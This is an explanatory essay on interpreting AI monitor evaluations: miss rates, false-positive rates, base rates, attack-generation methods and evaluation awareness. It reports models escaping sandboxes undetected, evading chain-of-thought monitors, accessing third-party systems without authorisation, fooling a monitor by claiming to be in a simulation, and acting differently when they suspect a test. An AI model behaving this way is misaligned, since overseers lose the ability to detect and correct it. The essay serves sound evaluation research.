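1. Which episodes did the testers divide by?
2. What threshold did they use, and what false-positive rate did it give?
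3. Which benign episodes did they measure that rate on?
4. How many malicious and benign episodes did they have, and from how many different tasks?
5. How wide is the interval, and does it allow for an uncertain threshold?
6. What base rate do any claims about real use assume?
7. Why should the test episodes stand for real misbehaviour?

The order of the questions matters because one missing answer can make the later ones much less useful. For example, a narrow interval around a miss rate helps little if the reader doesn't know the false-positive rate. The last question is the hardest, and a test that does well on the other six can still be poor evidence about deployment.

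### Reading the denominator

In AISI's December 2026 tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can access and do. The monitor read the models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out in the weakest sandbox. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model AISI tested, which is code-named DERWENT and whose developer AISI has not disclosed.

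The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs (45% × 36%). An earlier model that never refused and escaped unnoticed in 14% of its runs would look less than a third as dangerous as Mythos 5.2 if testers left out refusals, but nearly as dangerous if they counted every run.

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when the aim is to learn what would happen if the model did try, since it might not refuse a request worded differently. But readers need both the 45% and the 64%, because the remaining attempts may not be typical. If the model refused mostly when the request was blatant, the attempts it did make may have been easier to hide.

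The 45% also includes failed escapes in its denominator, so it understates the share of escapes the monitor missed. If Mythos 5.2 escaped in 60% of its attempts, the monitor missed three-quarters of those escapes. An earlier model that escaped in 16% of its attempts would score 12% if the monitor missed the same share of its escapes. The rise from under 15% to 45% could therefore mean that newer models are better at escaping, better at hiding it, or both.

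Two other details limit how far the 45% applies. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so the rate for the weakest sandbox is probably too pessimistic for a company with a stronger one.

Anthropic's 2025 summary of SHADE-Arena shows how the definition of success can change the impression a result gives. When success required completing both the user's task and the side task without detection, none of the 14 models tested succeeded more than 30% of the time, and most succeeded less than 10% of the time. Anthropic called this good news because it meant current models couldn't carry out these dangerous behaviours. But when models didn't have to finish the user's task, the strongest succeeded almost 60% of the time.

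### A miss rate without a false-positive rate

Griffin and colleagues state their denominator and their threshold. The monitor, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, rates the severity of what it finds, and any rating below 2 counts as a miss. But they give no false-positive rate for the monitor and no results on benign episodes from which a reader could calculate one.

The missing false-positive rate does not undermine their main finding, which is about how the miss rate changes between sets of attacks. They used the same monitor and threshold throughout, so the false-positive rate on honest work was the same for every set. But without knowing that rate, readers can't tell whether the highest miss rate, 23.0%, is good or bad. It would be impressive if the monitor wrongly flags one honest episode in 10,000, and poor if it flags one in ten.

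The missing false-positive rate can't be taken from OpenAI's alert counts. Those counts suggest that OpenAI's production monitoring raises few false alarms, but Griffin and colleagues don't explain how their severity ratings correspond to OpenAI's alert levels. It would be better to measure the rate on honest infrastructure work by the same agent, Qwen 3.8 27B, because honest work by another agent or by people could give a different rate, as it did in Debsarkar and Nahata's backdoor tests.

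Comparisons between models need the same information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz infers that this kind of monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most, though monitors that read both reasoning and actions could still catch some attempts. The statement alone can't support that conclusion, because "better" could mean that the miss rate rose from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 80%, and the results of the other tests aren't given.

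### Assumed base rates

Developers rarely know their base rate, but they can state an assumption and explain where it comes from. That explanation includes which episodes they count, because counting episodes in which the misbehaviour could hardly have occurred can greatly change the base rate.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. All four happened during security tests that one outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

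Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. This search found the same four incidents, or one per 120 million transcripts, and no others as severe.

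The second rate, one in 120 million, is more than 2,500 times lower than the first, one in 47,000. This does not mean that the models were better behaved than Anthropic had thought, because in 98% of the 481 million transcripts the first stage of the search found no signs of internet access that called for closer review. A company that gives its agents internet access should therefore not use one in 120 million as its base rate. Even the rate of one in 47,000 comes from three incidents in a very unusual situation.

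The size of the search also shows why precision matters. After the first stage, Anthropic used Claude to review the remaining 9.2 million transcripts. If that review had a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would have raised about 920 false alarms, along with the four real incidents.

Finding all four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search missed nothing else. Even if the incidents were independent, four catches out of four support only a catch rate above about 47%. A single partner was behind all four, so they probably had much in common, and a different kind of incident could have been harder to find.

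### How the miss rate depends on the test episodes

Griffin and colleagues' main experiment shows why the last of the seven questions is the hardest. They kept the monitor and the 30 tasks the same and changed only how they produced the malicious episodes. The monitor missed 0.2% of completed side tasks when they gave the agent basic instructions and 23.0% when they used their most effective method.

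The lower 95% interval ends at 1.2% and the higher one starts at 10.8%, nine times as high, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The two most effective methods, at 20.8% and 23.0%, are much too close to tell which was better.

The measured miss rate depended on effort as well as method. If Griffin and colleagues had stopped at the lightest version of three of their methods, the highest miss rate they found would have been 5.1%. They tried to improve the attacks for several weeks with limited success before they found three distinct ways past the monitor. A team with an earlier deadline could have honestly reported a miss rate of 0.5% or less and concluded that the monitor was robust.

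The results changed again when Griffin and colleagues tested software-development tasks and ran the same monitoring instructions on Qwen 3.8 27B instead of GPT-5.4. The table gives the highest miss rate each method reached in the main experiments.

| How testers produced the episodes | Infrastructure, GPT-5.4 monitor | Software, GPT-5.4 monitor | Infrastructure, Qwen monitor | Software, Qwen monitor |
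|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Optimised instructions | 6.4% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 36.8% |
| Further training | 20.8% | 0.7% | 20.4% | 34.5% |
| Starting from completed attacks | 23.0% | 16.2% | 16.0% | 27.9% |

Attacks were harder to catch on infrastructure tasks than on software tasks under the GPT-5.4 monitor, but easier under the Qwen monitor. Someone who tested only optimised instructions on software tasks would have found a miss rate of 0.2% with the GPT-5.4 monitor and 36.8% with the Qwen monitor, and might have concluded that the GPT-5.4 monitor was nearly perfect.

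The two monitors' rates are not fully comparable because Griffin and colleagues used the Qwen monitor, but not the GPT-5.4 monitor, while developing attacks. The GPT-5.4 monitor's miss rates therefore come from attacks prepared against other monitors, and attacks developed directly against it could be stronger. The agent was also less capable than the GPT-5.4 monitor, whereas in most deployments of the best models the agent is at least as capable as the monitor. For both reasons, 23.0% should not be treated as an upper limit.

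### Legitimacy arguments

Griffin and colleagues define the rate a company would like to know as the probability that, if the agent were deployed, the monitor would fail to flag the record containing the agent's first dangerous action. No such records exist before deployment, so testers measure the miss rate on substitutes.

The substitutes can differ from real misbehaviour. The agent's instructions, or even its weights, are not the ones the company will deploy. The environment is a safe imitation, and real harm may not look like any side task the testers thought of. Replaying past incidents avoids some of these problems, but those incidents usually involved a different model, and the next dangerous action may be a new kind.

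Griffin and colleagues found visible traces of these differences in their episodes. Testers usually remove the instruction to misbehave before the monitor reads the record, but the agent may still mention a "side task" that nobody seems to have requested, and monitors often quote that phrase when they flag the episode. The agent may also repeat other words from the removed instruction, such as "exfiltrate". A real misaligned agent might never use these words, in which case the test would make the monitor look better than it is.

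Calibrating on benign episodes does not remove this problem. An honest agent with no side task has no reason to mention one, so a monitor could separate benign episodes from attacks partly by vocabulary. Its ROC curve would look excellent, but some of the catches would come from clues that exist only in the test.

Other traces make the monitor look worse. In some episodes, the agent wrote as though the user had asked for the harmful task. The monitor sometimes passed these, with the explanation that the agent must have seen an instruction missing from the monitor's input, or had imagined one and made an honest mistake. These misses matter only if a deployed agent would ever write that way. Removing the obvious traces may therefore raise the miss rate in some tests and lower it in others.

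Griffin and colleagues therefore want every claim about deployment to come with a "legitimacy argument", an explicit explanation of why results on the test episodes support a particular conclusion about real ones. With results as varied as theirs, anyone who thinks the true miss rate is closer to 0.5% than to 23.0% has to argue that the basic instructions are a better guide to real misbehaviour than the most effective attacks. If the results fell in a narrow range, the testers would still have to show that greater effort, or a method they didn't try, would not have widened it.

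A common defense of an unrealistic test is that it is conservative, meaning deliberately harder for the monitor than real use. Testers might give the attacker more information, attempts or time than a deployed agent would have. If the monitor still catches almost everything, the argument goes, the extra difficulty makes up for the lack of realism.

One of the two objections that Griffin and colleagues raise is that a very hard test may produce a high miss rate that people can dismiss by saying no real agent would have such advantages. The harder the test, the easier this is to say. A company could then be reassured if the monitor did well but would not worry if it did badly.

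They also object that, without very conservative choices, it is hard to show that a test is conservative at all. Engineers know that more weight puts more strain on a bridge, but testers may not know which features of an episode make it harder for a monitor. When Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, for example, its claims that it was in a simulation led Anthropic's offline monitor to classify the activity as allowed. As far as Griffin and colleagues know, no published method of producing attacks had led an agent to reason in exactly this way, and no monitor evaluation had caught the failure.

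Before a test, developers could publish the miss rate at which they would delay a release or add another safeguard, and the advantages they intend to give the attacker. This would partly address the worry about dismissing bad results, because developers would find it harder to call those advantages unrealistic afterwards. Such a commitment would not help with features that nobody has thought to test, and Griffin and colleagues regard constructing convincing legitimacy arguments as an open problem.

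A high miss rate is therefore more informative than a low one. A rate of 23.0% proves that the monitor often misses some harmful episodes, though it doesn't show how likely a deployed agent is to produce them. A rate of 0.2% shows only that the monitor catches the episodes those testers made. A low rate deserves more weight if the testers used several methods and reported how long they tried and how the rate changed with more effort. If the rate was still rising when they stopped, they had probably not found its maximum.

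### Agents that suspect a test

A test is also less representative if the agent behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技 cites AISI's report as saying that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored.

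The 96% doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity in each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

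The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and don't conflict, since a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. The 43% depends on the judge's cut-off of 6, just as a monitor's catch rate depends on its threshold.

Cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of test awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. That effect matters more than how often the model suspects a test. Results would be trustworthy even if a model always suspected a test, as long as it behaved the same way regardless. But they could be seriously misleading if it behaved much better when it suspected a test, even if it rarely did.

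In evasion tests, an agent's suspicion that it is being tested could raise or lower the miss rate. Testers have told the agent to misbehave, so they aren't measuring whether it would choose to. But a suspicious agent might refuse more often, which would remove runs from some denominators. It might also make less effort to hide, which would lower the miss rate. If it writes in its reasoning that the situation is only a test, a monitor could treat that as a warning sign or, as in the Mythos 5 incident, as an excuse.

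Testers could start by reporting the miss rate separately for episodes in which the agent did and did not mention a possible test. At the level of awareness AISI found, too few episodes would lack a mention to estimate their miss rate precisely. If the agent mentioned a test in 96% of 200 malicious episodes, only eight would remain. If the monitor missed three of them, the interval for the miss rate would run from about 9% to 76%. The two groups might also differ in other ways, since an agent is probably more likely to suspect a test when the task is strange or the harm is obvious.

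A better experiment would give the agent versions of the same task that differ only in how realistic their details are, and compare the monitor's miss rate on each. The agent could still suspect a test without writing that down, so developers would also need evidence from the model's internal activity, like the kind Anthropic used in its audits.

### A model report

The next table is a short report on the invented test, with answers to all seven questions. It assumes that each malicious episode came from a different task and that the benign episodes were honest work by the same agent. It also adds invented results on test awareness.

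| Item | Result for the invented monitor |
|---|---|
| Denominator | 200 completed side tasks, from 300 attempts; the monitor also flagged 70 of the 100 failures |
| Threshold | 80 out of 100, set to flag 1% of benign episodes |
| False-positive rate | 1% (10 of 1,000 benign episodes; 95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%), measured on the episodes used to set the threshold |
| Miss rate | 40% (80 of 200; 95% interval about 31% to 55%, allowing for the uncertain threshold) |
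| Miss rate at other false-positive rates | 55% at 0.4%; 18% at 5% |
| Attempts ending in undetected harm | 27% (80 of 300) |
| Precision in real use | 0.6%, if one episode in 10,000 is malicious |
| Test awareness | The agent mentioned a possible test in 30 of the 200 episodes; the monitor missed 14 of those and 66 of the other 170 |
| Relevance to real misbehaviour | The agent had instructions to misbehave and hide it; the testers have no evidence that real attempts would be easier to catch, so they do not offer 40% as an upper limit |
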